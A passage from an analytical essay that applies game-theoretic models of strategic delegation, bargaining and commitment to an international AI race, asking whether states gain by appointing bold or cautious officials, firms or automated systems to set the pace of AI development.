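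Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds, in which each country earns returns from ordinary AI progress until AGI arrives. Suppose the prizes are the same, the harm is 1, AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, and each country commits to one pace until it does. Mutual restraint can then last if keeping to the baseline earns as little as 0.11 more per round than accelerating. With a delegate who ignored the harm entirely, the gap would have to be 0.22, which is still small. If the chance per round rises to 50 per cent, the figures become 1 and 2, so in this version the choice of delegate matters most when AGI seems close.

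Chicken can arise in the RAND model only under conditions that Abraham and colleagues consider implausible, such as a slower country being more likely to finish first. But they acknowledge that the game would change if a catastrophe were more likely with two countries accelerating than with one. Suppose the first country to accelerate causes a harm of 1 and the second adds 3. If both stay at the baseline, each still gets 6. If only one accelerates, it gets 7 and its rival gets 3. If both accelerate, each gets 2. These payoffs make the game Chicken. A delegate with a θ below two thirds accelerates whatever B does, and B then does best to hold back. The case for a bold delegate therefore depends on the second country to accelerate adding much more danger than the first.

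In the model from Roussel and colleagues, the 15 per cent risk of catastrophe depends only on whether the winner raced, so it is still 15 per cent when both countries race. If the two countries are equally capable and the measure of uncertainty about the technology is 0.2, one of the values the researchers examine, a country that pauses while its rival races has a 32 per cent chance of winning. The overall risk is then about 10 per cent. The first country to race therefore adds about 10 percentage points of risk, and the second adds about 5.

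This gives a country less reason to pause when its rival is racing, the opposite of Chicken. The formulas also imply that, if a catastrophe does any harm, a country that would race against a paused rival would also race against a racing one, so a bold delegate can never make such a country pause.

### Cautious delegates and trust

In the RAND model with the same prizes and a harm of 3, each country is willing to hold back only if it trusts the other to do the same. If both keep to the baseline, each gets 6, and a country that accelerated alone would get only 5. If both accelerate, each gets 3, and a country that slowed down alone would get only 1.

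A delegate with a θ below two thirds rules out this possibility. He accelerates whatever B does, so B accelerates too, and A's payoff falls from 6 to 3. Milder boldness also does damage, because the delegate needs more confidence that B will keep to the baseline before he does so himself. A itself would need to think this at least 67 per cent likely, a delegate with a θ of 0.8 would need 83 per cent, and one with a θ of 2 would need only 33 per cent. B knows this, so a cautious delegate also gives B more reason to expect restraint from A. He cannot guarantee restraint, however. If he became convinced that B was accelerating, he would too, since in this model the harm would come anyway.

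In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman call this kind of problem a trust dilemma. Suppose two states get 10 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with nothing. A state then does best to cooperate if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will too. Katzke and Futerman argue on similar grounds that checks on an agreement could be far from perfect and still be good enough. Each state needs less certainty the worse a joint race would be compared with cooperation.

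In that situation, A has little to gain from frightening B. If A appoints a delegate who would race even against a cooperating rival, B races too, and A gets 1 instead of 10. A delegate who would cooperate even against a racing rival leads B to cooperate, since B then gets 10 by cooperating and only 2 by racing. Katzke and Futerman point out that if one state were committed to cooperating in all circumstances, the other would cooperate as well. They doubt that a state can make this commitment for itself, but a cautious delegate might provide it, if the state would really leave the delegate in charge while its rival raced ahead.

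The model from Roussel and colleagues lets us estimate how cautious he would have to be. It sets the value of winning safely at 1 and measures the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence against it. If two countries are again equally capable, the uncertainty is 0.2, and the loser gets nothing even without a catastrophe, a country responds to a pause by pausing if the harm is above 0.76, but responds to racing by pausing only if the harm is above 2.16. If both countries put the harm at 2, they may end up either both pausing or both racing.

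A delegate with a θ of 1.1 counts the cost as 2.2 and pauses whatever B does. B's best response is to pause too, which gives A an expected payoff of 0.5, compared with 0.125 if both had raced. Even if B raced, A would get 0.117, so the appointment carries almost no risk. But if the measure of uncertainty is 0.1, a small lead is worth much more, and the cost must exceed 8.9 before a country will pause against a racing rival. A delegate would then have to weigh catastrophe more than four times as heavily as A does. A government would find it hard to appoint such a delegate and even harder to convince a rival that it would keep him.

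### Once the race is under way

The weight a delegate puts on catastrophe may stop mattering late in a race. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states that can each deploy AGI at any moment. The first to deploy gets nearly all the benefit if the system is safe, and both suffer equally if it is not. More time spent on research makes the system more likely to be safe.

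Suppose the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, a catastrophe would do 100 in harm to each state, and deployment costs 8. If A deploys a system worth V first, it expects 0.8V − 20 − 8. If B deploys first, A expects −20. Deploying first is therefore better for A whenever V is above 10. The expected harm is the same whichever state deploys, so its size doesn't affect this threshold. But A expects a net gain from deploying only if V is above 35. Tan calls the range between 10 and 35 the "suicide region", in which a rational state deploys even though it expects a net loss.

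The harm also cancels out for any delegate, because multiplying it by θ changes both sides of the comparison equally. Bold, cautious and neutral delegates would all deploy at 10. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that does not attack avoids the harm. With the same numbers, a first strike becomes worthwhile only at 35, or at 22.5 for a delegate with a θ of 0.5. Schelling's examples of delegates with nuclear weapons may therefore be a poor guide to AGI, at least when a rival would deploy as soon as one's own side hesitated.

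The result is weakest in assuming that A is in that position. The harm cancels only because, if A doesn't deploy, B will deploy at once with the same chance of failure. If B would also wait, A could avoid the danger by waiting, and the weight on catastrophe would matter again. Tan accepts that Abraham and colleagues' model describes the choice before a race begins, and argues that his own describes a race in which each side already assumes the other will accelerate. A state that hopes to influence its rival through its choice of delegate would have to act before then.

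The result changes if A thinks its safety work is better than B's. Suppose A believes its own system is 80 per cent likely to be safe and B's only 75 per cent. Letting B go first now adds 5 to the harm that A expects, so A deploys once V reaches 3.75 instead of 10. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium", and attributes such reasoning to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. A delegate with a θ of 0.5 would wait until V reached about 6.9, while one with a θ of 2 would deploy immediately, whatever the system was worth. The delegate who fears catastrophe most is the quickest to deploy, because he most wants to prevent the rival from deploying first. A government that appoints a worried AI executive in the hope of restraint should therefore also ask which firms' systems he considers safest.

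One of Tan's remedies is to make whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage. Because only the side that deploys is liable, the liability does not cancel out when a side compares deploying with letting its rival deploy. A delegate might have a similar effect if he minded causing a catastrophe much more than suffering one caused by the rival. He would wait longer, but this would not stop the rival from deploying first.

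*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, models when a state that is behind in a race takes risks. Two states' technical knowledge grows randomly over time. In each period, a state can wait, use a safer version of a technology, or use a more capable version that is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster for both. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state does not use risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and it is close behind, it takes more risk with safety to improve its chances, which may push the leader to take greater risks too.

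A bold delegate would add little for a leading state whose rival is weak, because that rival would hold back anyway. A capable and hostile rival might gamble as soon as the delegate pulled ahead. The states most anxious about each other would then have the least to gain from boldness, at least if their capabilities are close. In Stafford and colleagues' model, greater hostility never lowers the risk of disaster.

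They also find that making a technology safer can increase the total risk, because states may respond by using more dangerous versions of it. A bold delegate also chooses more dangerous versions, even though the technology is no safer. Halving the weight he gives to catastrophe affects his choice as much as halving its probability would.

### Several firms in one country

When a state lets its AI companies set the pace, the number of companies matters as well as their views. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes two other relevant models from the same year. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that choose how fast to advance when both face the same risk of disaster. They find that the firms can go on racing indefinitely if the risk is low but not if it is high, and that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues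 show that dividing an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

The first example in this section can show how competition at home might affect a rival abroad. Suppose A leaves the decision to several identical firms, and the country's total spending at any given speed is unchanged. Each firm receives the whole benefit of its own speed but bears only an equal share of the harm to A, so it ignores the harm its speed causes to the other firms. Two such firms together choose the same speed as a single delegate with a θ of 0.5, three choose the same speed as one with a θ of one third, and so on.

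With two firms, A therefore gets the ideal payoff of 14.4, even though nobody in either firm thinks catastrophe is less likely or less terrible than the government does. With seven firms, A's payoff falls back to 8, and with more than seven A would do better to keep the decision. If the firms together bore only part of A's harm, because most of the victims were outsiders, A would reach that point with fewer firms. If B responded to a faster A by speeding up, as in the second example, delegating to even two firms would lower A's payoff from −16 to −49.8.

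## Models of bargaining between states: choosing a hawkish leader

In the races described so far, each state could influence its rival only through its own speed. States can also bargain, with one offering the other money, territory or some other concession to avoid a costly contest. Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Political Bias and War*, ask what kind of leader a country would want to bargain for it. They trace war to countries choosing overly aggressive agents, and compare this part of their model to Fershtman and Judd's model of owners and managers. Jackson and Morelli's model is about wars over wealth, but a full-speed AI race is similar in that either side can start one, both bear its costs, and the winner gains at the loser's expense.

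### When a leader wants war

In Jackson and Morelli's model, war costs each country a fraction C of its wealth, and the winner takes a fraction G of the loser's wealth. In one example, C is 0.1, G is 0.4, and two countries each have a wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning. Each country spends 10 on the war and then either gains or loses 40, so on average it ends up 10 poorer.

A leader's share of the gains from war may differ from his share of the losses. Jackson and Morelli define political bias, B, as the leader's share of the gains divided by his share of what is at risk. A ruler who controls 5 per cent of the country's wealth but would keep 10 per cent of the spoils has a B of 2. Personal glory or power can also raise B. A leader who expects to lose office after a defeat may have a B below 1.

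If p is the country's chance of winning, its leader wants war when

B × p × G × (rival's wealth) > [C + (1 − p) × G] × (own wealth)

The left side is the expected gain multiplied by the leader's bias, B, and the right side is the expected loss. In the example, this becomes 20B > 30, so a leader wants war if B is above 1.5.

A leader who counts gains double makes the same choices as one who counts losses at half their value. A political bias of 2 therefore works like a θ of 0.5, except that it applies to every loss from the contest, not only to catastrophe. *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (2021) models bias as a weight on losses, multiplying the cost of war by a factor for the leader and leaving it unchanged for the citizens.

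### Buying peace

If only one of the two leaders wants war, the other country can offer him a payment, which Jackson and Morelli call a transfer. They first assume that a country that accepts a payment can commit to keeping the peace. In the example, an unbiased rival expects to lose 10 in a war, so it will pay up to 10 to avoid one. The hawkish leader values a payment the same way he values the spoils of war, and accepts any payment of at least 20 − 30/B.

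| Leader's bias (B) | Smallest payment he accepts | Result against an unbiased rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None needed | Peace, no payment |
| 2 | 5 | Peace, his country gains 5 |
| 2.5 | 8 | Peace, his country gains 8 |
| 3 | 10 | Peace, his country gains 10 |
| 4 | 12.5 | War, each country loses 10 |

The citizens do best with a leader whose B is exactly 3. With a slightly bolder leader, they lose 10 instead of gaining 10, because he demands more than the rival will accept. In Chicken, by contrast, extra boldness does no harm as long as the rival gives way.

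Choosing a hawkish leader also creates a new risk of war. Jackson and Morelli prove that two countries with unbiased leaders never fight if they can make enforceable payments, because war destroys wealth and some payment always leaves both better off than fighting would. They suggest this as one reason why democracies rarely fight each other, hypothesizing that democratic leaders tend to be less biased.

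Without transfers, citizens prefer an unbiased leader, because the only decision left is whether to fight, and an unbiased leader decides that as they would. In the first race in the previous section, by contrast, a bold delegate helped state A even without transfers, because the rival's best response was to slow down.

An unbiased rival will pay more to avoid a more destructive war, up to 30 if C is 0.3 instead of 0.1. According to the model's formulas, a leader wants war at this higher C only if his B is above 2.5, and even the most biased leader demands less than 20. An unbiased rival can therefore pay any hawk enough to prevent war. But if both countries have leaders who want war, each expects to lose 30. Applied to AI, this means that a greater danger of catastrophe increases both the benefit of a bold delegate against a cautious rival and the harm against a bold one.

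### When both countries choose

Suppose both countries in the original example choose leaders with a B of 2. Both leaders want war, so no payment can prevent it. Each country expects to lose 10, but its leader, who counts gains double, expects to gain 10. The table shows the citizens' payoffs, with A's first, when each country chooses between an unbiased leader and such a hawk.

| | Rival chooses B = 1 | Rival chooses B = 2 |
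|---|---|---|
| **A chooses B = 1** | 0, 0 | −5, 5 |
| **A chooses B = 2** | 5, −5 | −10, −10 |

This is Chicken again, which Jackson and Morelli call Hawk-Dove. If neither country knows the other's choice, each picks a hawk half the time in the mixed equilibrium. Each then expects to lose 2.5, and they fight one time in four. If neither could appoint a hawk, they would stay at peace and lose nothing.

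A country that chooses its leader first and in public does better. In the example, it picks a leader with a B of 3 and collects 10. But its rival then loses 10 whether it pays or fights, so the rival would lose nothing more by appointing a hawk of its own. A slightly smaller demand would give the rival a reason to pay.

Jackson and Morelli show that, when both countries have some chance of winning, there is always an equilibrium without war. In every such equilibrium both leaders have a B of at least 1, and at least one has a B above 1. The country that pays may also want a mild hawk. If A's leader has a B of 2 and the rival's has a B of 1.25, the rival's leader will pay at most 5, which is what A's leader demands. A could not gain by choosing a bolder leader, because a bolder leader's higher demand would lead to war. There can also be equilibria in which both countries choose leaders so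 extreme that war is unavoidable. Jackson and Morelli find these less plausible, because each country makes its extreme choice only because it expects the other to do the same.

War becomes more likely if the countries must choose their leaders before they know what they could win in a war. In another of the paper's examples, G may turn out to be 0.4 or 0.6, and one country chooses its leader first. A leader with a B of 3 collects 10 if G is 0.4, but if G is 0.6 he demands 16.7 and the result is war. A leader with a B of 2 collects 5 if G is 0.4 and 10 if it is 0.6, and avoids war in both cases. If G has a 90 per cent chance of being 0.4, the bolder leader brings in 8 on average and the milder one 5.5, so the country chooses the bolder leader and accepts a 10 per cent chance of war. It would choose the milder leader only if the chance that G is 0.6 were above 20 per cent.

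Jackson and Morelli expect uncertainty about future wealth or military power to have a similar effect. They conclude that payments and enforceable treaties may indirectly cause war by giving countries a reason to choose biased leaders. A state choosing who will run its AI policy faces similar uncertainty if it doesn't yet know how much the winner of the AI race will gain.

### Long-lived leaders and weaker states

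Jackson and Morelli's main analysis deals with a single crisis. Krainin and Slinkman (2017), in *Bargaining with a biased autocrat*, extend it to a leader who stays in power for a long time. In their model, a country that can select its leader always selects one biased towards war. War sometimes breaks out only after a substantial delay, so a long peace under a hawk does not show that appointing him was safe. A rival may also attack sooner if it expects a more hawkish successor.

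They also find that when power is uneven, a country might select an aggressive leader who eventually takes it to war. They apply this finding to civil wars, where an especially disadvantaged rebel group might choose such a leader to bargain with the government.

Jackson and Morelli's formulas suggest one reason a hawk may be more useful to the weaker side. Suppose one country has a wealth of 100 and the other 50, each country's chance of winning is proportional to its wealth, and C and G are 0.1 and 0.4 as before. An unbiased country then expects to lose only what it spends on the war, 10 for the richer country and 5 for the poorer. A hawk leading the poorer country can therefore extract up to 10 from the richer one, while a hawk leading the richer country can extract only up to 5. The leader of the poorer country also needs less bias to want war (a B above 1.375, compared with 1.75), because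 he has less to lose and more to win.

In the models of competing firms, the stronger firm gained most from aggressive managers. If states can bargain, the one that is behind in AI may gain more from a bold delegate, provided that the leading state has more to lose from an all-out race. That might not be true if a catastrophe would harm both equally.

### Hawks as peacemakers

A hawk may also be useful to a state that wants an agreement. *The Politics of Risking Peace* (Schultz, 2005) models two states that distrust each other and try to learn over two periods whether they can cooperate. Hawks and doves in this model differ in their beliefs about the other state's motives (Bandyopadhyay, Chattopadhyay and Oak, 2022, *A Model of Conflict and Leadership*). Doves start out optimistic and hawks pessimistic.

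Peace made by a hawk may last longer because voters have better grounds to trust a rival when someone who expected the worst of it decides to cooperate. Hard-liners also find it harder to dismiss the agreement as naive. Similarly, an official known for wanting faster AI development might be better able to defend a limit on training than one who had always wanted to slow down.

*Reacting to the Olive Branch* argues that foreign audiences should find a dove's peace offer more sincere than a hawk's. In its two survey experiments, foreign doves won more support for cooperation from Americans than foreign hawks did. *To Agree or Not to Agree*, an article on rivalries between states, treats the advantages of hawks and doves as symmetrical, because a leader must be both willing to make peace abroad and able to get it accepted at home, and each type has an advantage in one of these.

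A country may elect a hawk for reasons other than influencing a rival. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues show how elections alone can favour hawks. In their model, a leader decides how much disputed land to keep. Keeping more provokes more violence from an insurgent group, but an able leader handles that violence better. Voters cannot observe a leader's ability, so they take a tough policy as a sign of it, and leaders therefore keep more land than they otherwise would. Genuine hawks find this easier than doves do, and under some conditions they are more likely to win re-election. Voters may end up worse off than if they had committed to re-electing every leader.

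A rival deciding how to respond to a leader's toughness needs to know whether it will last beyond the election. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues cite evidence that doves start fewer conflicts when term limits prevent them from running again, but that term limits don't have this effect on hawks. A rival may therefore find it easier to wait out an official who talks tough about an AI race to win votes than one who means it.

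### What a rival in an AI race could offer

None of these models deals with AI, so they apply to it only by analogy. In exchange for restraint, a rival might offer advanced chips, access to its markets or limits on its own AI training.

The offer has to appeal to the delegate as well as to his state. Jackson and Morelli assume that a leader with a B of 2, who counts the spoils of war double, also counts payments double. If he valued payments as his country does, he would demand 10 instead of 5, and an unbiased rival could not buy off a leader with a higher B. An official who wants his country to be first to AGI may care little about lower tariffs. An AI company might agree to slow down in return for access to foreign customers, but much of the benefit would go to its shareholders.

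Chips would be a risky payment because they help the recipient race. Jackson and Morelli give an example in which a payment strengthens the recipient and countries cannot commit to peace. Both countries again have a wealth of 100 and an equal chance of winning, but C and G are both 0.1 and the hawk's B is 4. The rival would pay up to 10 to avoid war. A payment of 8 barely changes the odds and prevents war. A payment of 10 raises the hawk's chance of winning to 75 per cent, and he attacks anyway.

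Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, call this problem "Ethelred's trap", after the English king who tried to buy off Danish invaders. They suggest that a series of short-term deals could solve it if the recipient can keep promises for a short time and its power rises smoothly with its wealth. For AI, renting out computing power month by month would fit this approach better than selling chips, because the supplier could cut off access if the recipient broke the agreement.

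A state can also withdraw access to its markets, and trade adds less directly to a rival's AI capability than chips do. But the threat of withdrawal would become less effective near the end of the race if the hawkish state expected victory to be worth far more than the lost trade.

Limits on training would slow the hawkish state's rival, which is what that state most wants. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) notes that states sometimes bargain over future power, for example by creating demilitarised zones or abandoning weapons programmes. Unlike a transfer of chips, a limit on training would also reduce the total danger. However, if the hawkish state then raced anyway, the limit would make it more likely to win.

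Both sides would need to be able to check such a deal, since the state that promised the limit could train in secret and the hawkish state could speed up. Katzke and Futerman argued that imperfect checks might be enough when two states both prefer joint restraint. But a delegate who would hold back only in exchange for a concession has a stronger motive than those states to cheat once he has received it.

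Jackson and Morelli suggest that international organisations might enforce an agreement, or that a country might keep its word so that others would pay it in future. Neither seems likely to be enough in a race between two leading AI states, because an international body would need power over both and the winner might never need another payment. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, suggests that advanced AI systems might make credible commitments that humans cannot. If such commitments became possible only late in the race, they would not help to enforce an earlier agreement to slow the race.

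## Models of imperfect commitment: appointments that are hidden or can be reversed

In the models described so far, the rival knows what the delegate wants and expects the delegate to stay in charge. Governments can rarely guarantee either, because they dismiss officials, overrule them and privately change their instructions. A rival that expects this may see no reason to slow down.

### Recalling the delegate

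In the first race example, state A appoints a delegate who gives catastrophe half the weight that A does. The delegate chooses a speed of 7.2, state B slows to 2.4, and A's payoff is 14.4. Once B has slowed down, A would do better to recall the delegate and choose its own best response, a speed of 4.8, which would raise its payoff to 20.2.

If B foresees the recall, it will not slow to 2.4. As long as both states can keep adjusting their speeds, each ends up at a speed of 4 with a payoff of 8, as if A had never appointed anyone. A does worse if B has to fix its speed first, perhaps by deciding how many data centres to build, while A can still recall the delegate and adjust. B knows that A will respond to a speed of y with 6 − y/2, so it chooses 7.2 and A responds with 2.4. B gets 14.4 and A gets −20.2, the reverse of what A intended.

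A law against dismissing the delegate would not fully solve the problem, because he might agree to slow down. By his own reckoning, he loses 4.3 if he slows from 7.2 to 4.8, while A gains 5.8. If A can pay him an amount between those two figures, both are better off. Economists call such a change to the original agreement renegotiation. Dewatripont and Maskin (1990), in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information*, point out that courts do not usually stop two parties from replacing a contract when both agree to the change.

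*Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties* (Dewatripont, 1988) considers a firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep a newcomer out of its market. The contract is meant to make the firm produce so much after entry that entering would be unprofitable. But once the newcomer has entered, the firm and its workers can both gain by agreeing on a lower output. If the firm and its workers both know all the relevant facts, the newcomer expects them to do this, so the contract does not deter entry.

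The contract can still deter entry if the firm or the workers have private information. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, explain that in Dewatripont's model the workers' union proposes the new contract after the firm has privately learned something that affects its profit. The union cannot trust the firm to report this truthfully, so they fail to agree on some reductions in output that would have helped both. A government might similarly struggle to pay a bold AI company to slow down. If only the company knew how much a slowdown would cost it, it could exaggerate the cost, and the government might refuse to pay.

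A may also suffer a loss from recalling the delegate, for example through a court case or a political row. When B is at 2.4, A gains 5.8 from the recall, so a loss of 6.5 would be enough to make A keep him. But if B stayed at 4, the delegate would choose 6.67, and A would gain 7.1 by recalling him. B could then force the recall by refusing to slow down. To prevent this, the loss has to exceed 7.1, so that A keeps the delegate even when the appointment has failed to influence B.

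Appointing a delegate can benefit A even if B is unsure that he will stay. Suppose there is an even chance that a court will remove him before the race begins, and B must choose its speed before it knows the ruling. B slows to 3.2. A gets 8.2 if the delegate stays and 14.6 if the court removes him, an average of 11.4, which is more than the 8 it would get without an appointment. This works only if A cannot influence the court, because A would prefer to have the delegate removed.

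### When the instructions are hidden

A rival may see the appointment but not the delegate's instructions. Suppose B knows that A has a delegate but not the weight, θ, that he gives to catastrophe. If B expected a θ of 0.5 and slowed to 2.4, A would do best to choose a delegate with a θ of 1, who would go at 4.8. B therefore cannot reasonably expect 0.5. The same argument rules out every weight except 1, so both states end up at 4, as they do when A is free to recall its delegate.

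Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, showed more generally that when contracts are hidden, the possible equilibrium outcomes are the same as if the principals had played the game themselves. This is a serious problem for the models of competing firms, in which each owner gains only because the rival's manager knows the contract. Rules that force companies to disclose executive pay offer one way to test how much hiding contracts matters in practice.

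Katz's result requires everyone to know that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent, such as motivating him and sharing risk. It also requires the principal and the agent to have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz expects these conditions to fail in most real cases. A principal may then include terms purely to motivate the agent, and those terms can also commit the agent to behave differently towards a rival. For example, if AI companies generally pay their executives in shares to make them work harder, a foreign government might expect those executives to favour growth, even without seeing their contracts.

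Hidden contracts can also matter when one side moves after the other. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002 working paper, published in a journal in 2004) illustrates this with a bargaining game. One player offers the other either $1 or $5 out of $6, and both get nothing if the second player refuses. A second player who decides for himself would accept $1, so the first player offers $1.

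Now suppose the second player can hire a delegate to respond for him. The contract can be tough, paying the delegate for refusing $1 or accepting $5, or weak, paying him for accepting either offer. The first player sees the delegate but not the contract. If hiring the delegate costs less than $4 in total, the second player gains from the tough contract as long as it brings an offer of $5. The weak contract would waste money, because the second player could accept $1 himself for free. The first player can therefore infer from the delegate's presence that the contract is tough, and offer $5.

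In other equilibria, the first player would assume that any delegate was weak, so the second player never hires one. Koçkesen and Ok argue that these equilibria are unreasonable, because nobody would go to the trouble of hiring a delegate by mistake. They prove that if the first player reasons this way, a sufficiently cheap delegate is worth hiring in a large class of games with sequential moves. They agree with Katz about games with simultaneous moves and a single equilibrium, such as the race example above. They add that when a simultaneous game has several equilibria, a visible and costly appointment may lead both sides to expect the one that the appointing side prefers. Chicken has several equilibria, so a state might gain from a bold delegate in that game even if the rival couldn't read his instructions.

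This argument is less convincing for governments than for the bargainer, who had no reason to hire anyone except to appear tough. A government needs somebody to run its AI policy anyway, so the rival learns little from the fact that someone holds the post. The rival might learn more if the government created an unusual post, or passed over obvious candidates to appoint a known accelerationist, someone who thinks AI development should go faster.

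Koçkesen and Ok also assume that nobody can change the contract after bargaining starts. If the delegate received an offer of $1, he and his employer would both gain by rewriting the contract so that he could accept it. Gerratana and Koçkesen show that the tough contract may stay in force if the employer can't see the offer. A delegate who asks for permission to accept may be telling the truth about a low offer, or may have a high one and want better pay. The employer may therefore refuse to change the contract, and the other player, expecting this, offers $5. In another game they analyse, however, the possibility of renegotiation removes the commitment even though the employer can't see the rival's move.

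Governments can also announce a mandate in public and then change it in private. Gerratana and Koçkesen describe a 1995 model of this by Caillaud, Jullien and Picard, in which the public contract may or may not commit anyone, depending partly on whether the two sides' actions are strategic substitutes or complements.

### When the rival might be mistaken

Even if a government makes its choice openly, the rival may misread it. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, claimed that any chance of a misreading, however small, eliminates the advantage of moving first. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example, which has the following payoffs, with the leader's listed first.

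| | Follower gives way | Follower stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pushes** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader holds back** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The leader gets 1 more by holding back than by pushing, whatever the follower does. If they choose at the same time, the leader holds back, the follower stands firm, and each gets 4. If the leader goes first and the follower sees the choice, the leader pushes, the follower gives way, and the leader gets 5.

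Suppose the follower receives a report of the leader's choice that is wrong one time in a hundred. If the follower is sure that the leader will push, it will treat a report of holding back as an error and give way. But then the leader can hold back and get 6, so the follower can't be sure that the leader will push. In the only equilibrium where neither side randomises, each gets 4, as if the leader had not moved first.

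van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring equilibria in which players randomise. In one such equilibrium of this example, the leader pushes 99 per cent of the time. A report of holding back is then equally likely to be true or false, so the follower has reason to take it seriously, and stands firm about half the time when it receives one. This is enough to discourage the leader from holding back more often. The leader expects 4.99, almost as much as with perfect reports. Turocy finds that an equilibrium of this kind exists as long as the report is at least 75 per cent accurate. At exactly 75 per cent, the leader can still expect 4.5.

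Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the two predictions on students in Berlin, using a game with the same structure. Each of 20 leaders played five rounds, meeting a new follower each time. When the reports were 99 per cent accurate, 13 leaders pushed in the first round and 19 in the fifth. At 90 per cent accuracy, the number rose from 7 to 14. In another session with 90 per cent accuracy, 11 leaders played ten rounds, and 9 of them pushed in each of the last three.

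The followers mostly treated the report as if it were the leader's actual choice. In the games with errors, they stood firm only 7.5 per cent of the time after a report that the leader had pushed. The leaders learned to rely on this. Small errors therefore seem to matter less in practice than Bagwell's argument suggests. However, the students gained experience over several rounds, which two states in an AI race might not be able to do.

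The rival must also make the effort to observe the appointment. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, even a small cost of observing the leader's choice removes the value of commitment. If the follower is certain what the leader will do, it has no reason to pay to check, and a leader who knows the follower won't check has no reason to keep to the commitment. The paper also finds that the value returns if the players are not fully rational. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024), the follower can buy a more or less precise signal of the leader's move, and commitment keeps its full value in at least one equilibrium.

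Major powers already spend heavily on watching each other, so the cost of surveillance is unlikely to be the main obstacle in an AI race. A foreign government can easily read an official's speeches, but it will find it harder to learn whether he really controls the pace of development and what the head of state has told him in private.

### How firmly different delegates bind

An adviser whom the head of government can dismiss at any time binds the state least. Even if the rival knows his views, it should expect the government to overrule him whenever the government would benefit. He can commit the state only if dismissing him would harm the government in some other way, for instance because he has a large following in the governing party.

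A law can protect an official by allowing dismissal only for misconduct. To remove him, the government would have to prove misconduct in court or change the law, which takes time and gives the rival some warning. But the government could also leave him in his post and cut his budget, move his powers to another agency, or persuade him to slow down in return for something he wants. The law therefore has to protect his authority as well as his job, and the rival has to believe that the government will obey it.

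A company is harder to redirect once it has spent its money. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* contrasts contracts, which the parties can undo by agreement, with capital investment, which they cannot easily undo. Suppose A's company has already spent the 25.9 needed for a speed of 7.2 on data centres that it cannot resell. If A then took control, slowing down would recover none of that money. With B at 2.4, each unit of speed still brings A 12 and adds at most 9.6 in expected harm, so A would keep the data centres running at full speed. B therefore does best to slow to 2.4 whoever runs A's company.

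In that case the investment commits A. The company's boldness adds no further commitment, and A could have built the data centres itself. The commitment is weaker if much of the expense recurs each year. If only half is sunk and the rest goes on electricity and staff, A would want to slow to 6.4 after taking control. Contracts with customers and lenders might make the company harder to redirect, because more people would have to agree to a change, but a government can still override many private contracts by law.

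An automated system that no human can stop would bind a state most firmly. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists destroying one's own options, moving first and sinking costs among the ways to commit without anyone else's help. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example of a driver in the game of Chicken who visibly throws away the steering wheel, and warns of an "arms race" in the commitments that AI assistants can make. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out, however, that a user who can shut down an AI agent is not committed to an action just because the agent's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, have been modified to make it take that action.

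*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, notes that this creates an incentive to delegate to machines. It also warns that the ability to commit could make threats and extortion more effective, and that people could be locked into commitments they made by mistake. Its proposed remedies include keeping humans in the loop and limiting how far AI systems can commit. But keeping a human in the loop gives a rival state a reason to doubt the commitment, so a government that wants to frighten its rival has a motive to reject these safeguards.

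Suppose A and B each lock a system into a speed of 7.2, each expecting the other to slow down. Each gets −43.2. Two human delegates with a θ of 0.5 would also race, but they would adjust to each other's speed and settle at 6, leaving each state with −18. A machine that adjusted its speed as those delegates do would avoid the worst result, though it would still be as bold as they are.

States might also use AI systems to commit themselves to restraint. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that AI agents could agree to avoid risky activities as long as others do the same, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* suggests that both principals might do better if their AI representatives could make commitments that the other side can verify. In the race example, two such systems could hold both states to the jointly best speed of 2.4. But each state would have to inspect the other's system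 closely enough to trust it, and neither may want to reveal that much about its most advanced technology.

### When the delegate has his own plans

A delegate whom nobody can dismiss may still stop being bold, for example after a serious accident. A rival that thinks persuasion or events could make the delegate more cautious has less reason to give way. The government could look for someone whose views never change, but then it couldn't count on that person to respond if AI turned out to be more dangerous than expected.

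Companies also have reason to depart from the government's plan because they answer to their shareholders. Suppose a company gives catastrophe half the weight that A does. It pays the full expense of faster progress but receives only half of A's benefit, because it can't charge for the rest, such as greater national security. The company then chooses a speed of only 2.4, and B speeds up to 4.8. A gets nothing, compared with 8 if it had kept the decision. Although the company worries less about catastrophe than A does, it gains so little from speed that it moves more slowly than A would.

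A could correct this by paying the company a subsidy of 6 for each unit of speed. That would raise the company's speed to 7.2, and B would slow to 2.4 if it saw the subsidy and expected it to continue. But once B had slowed, A would do best to cut the subsidy by more than half.

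## Models of the rival's reply to a bold appointment

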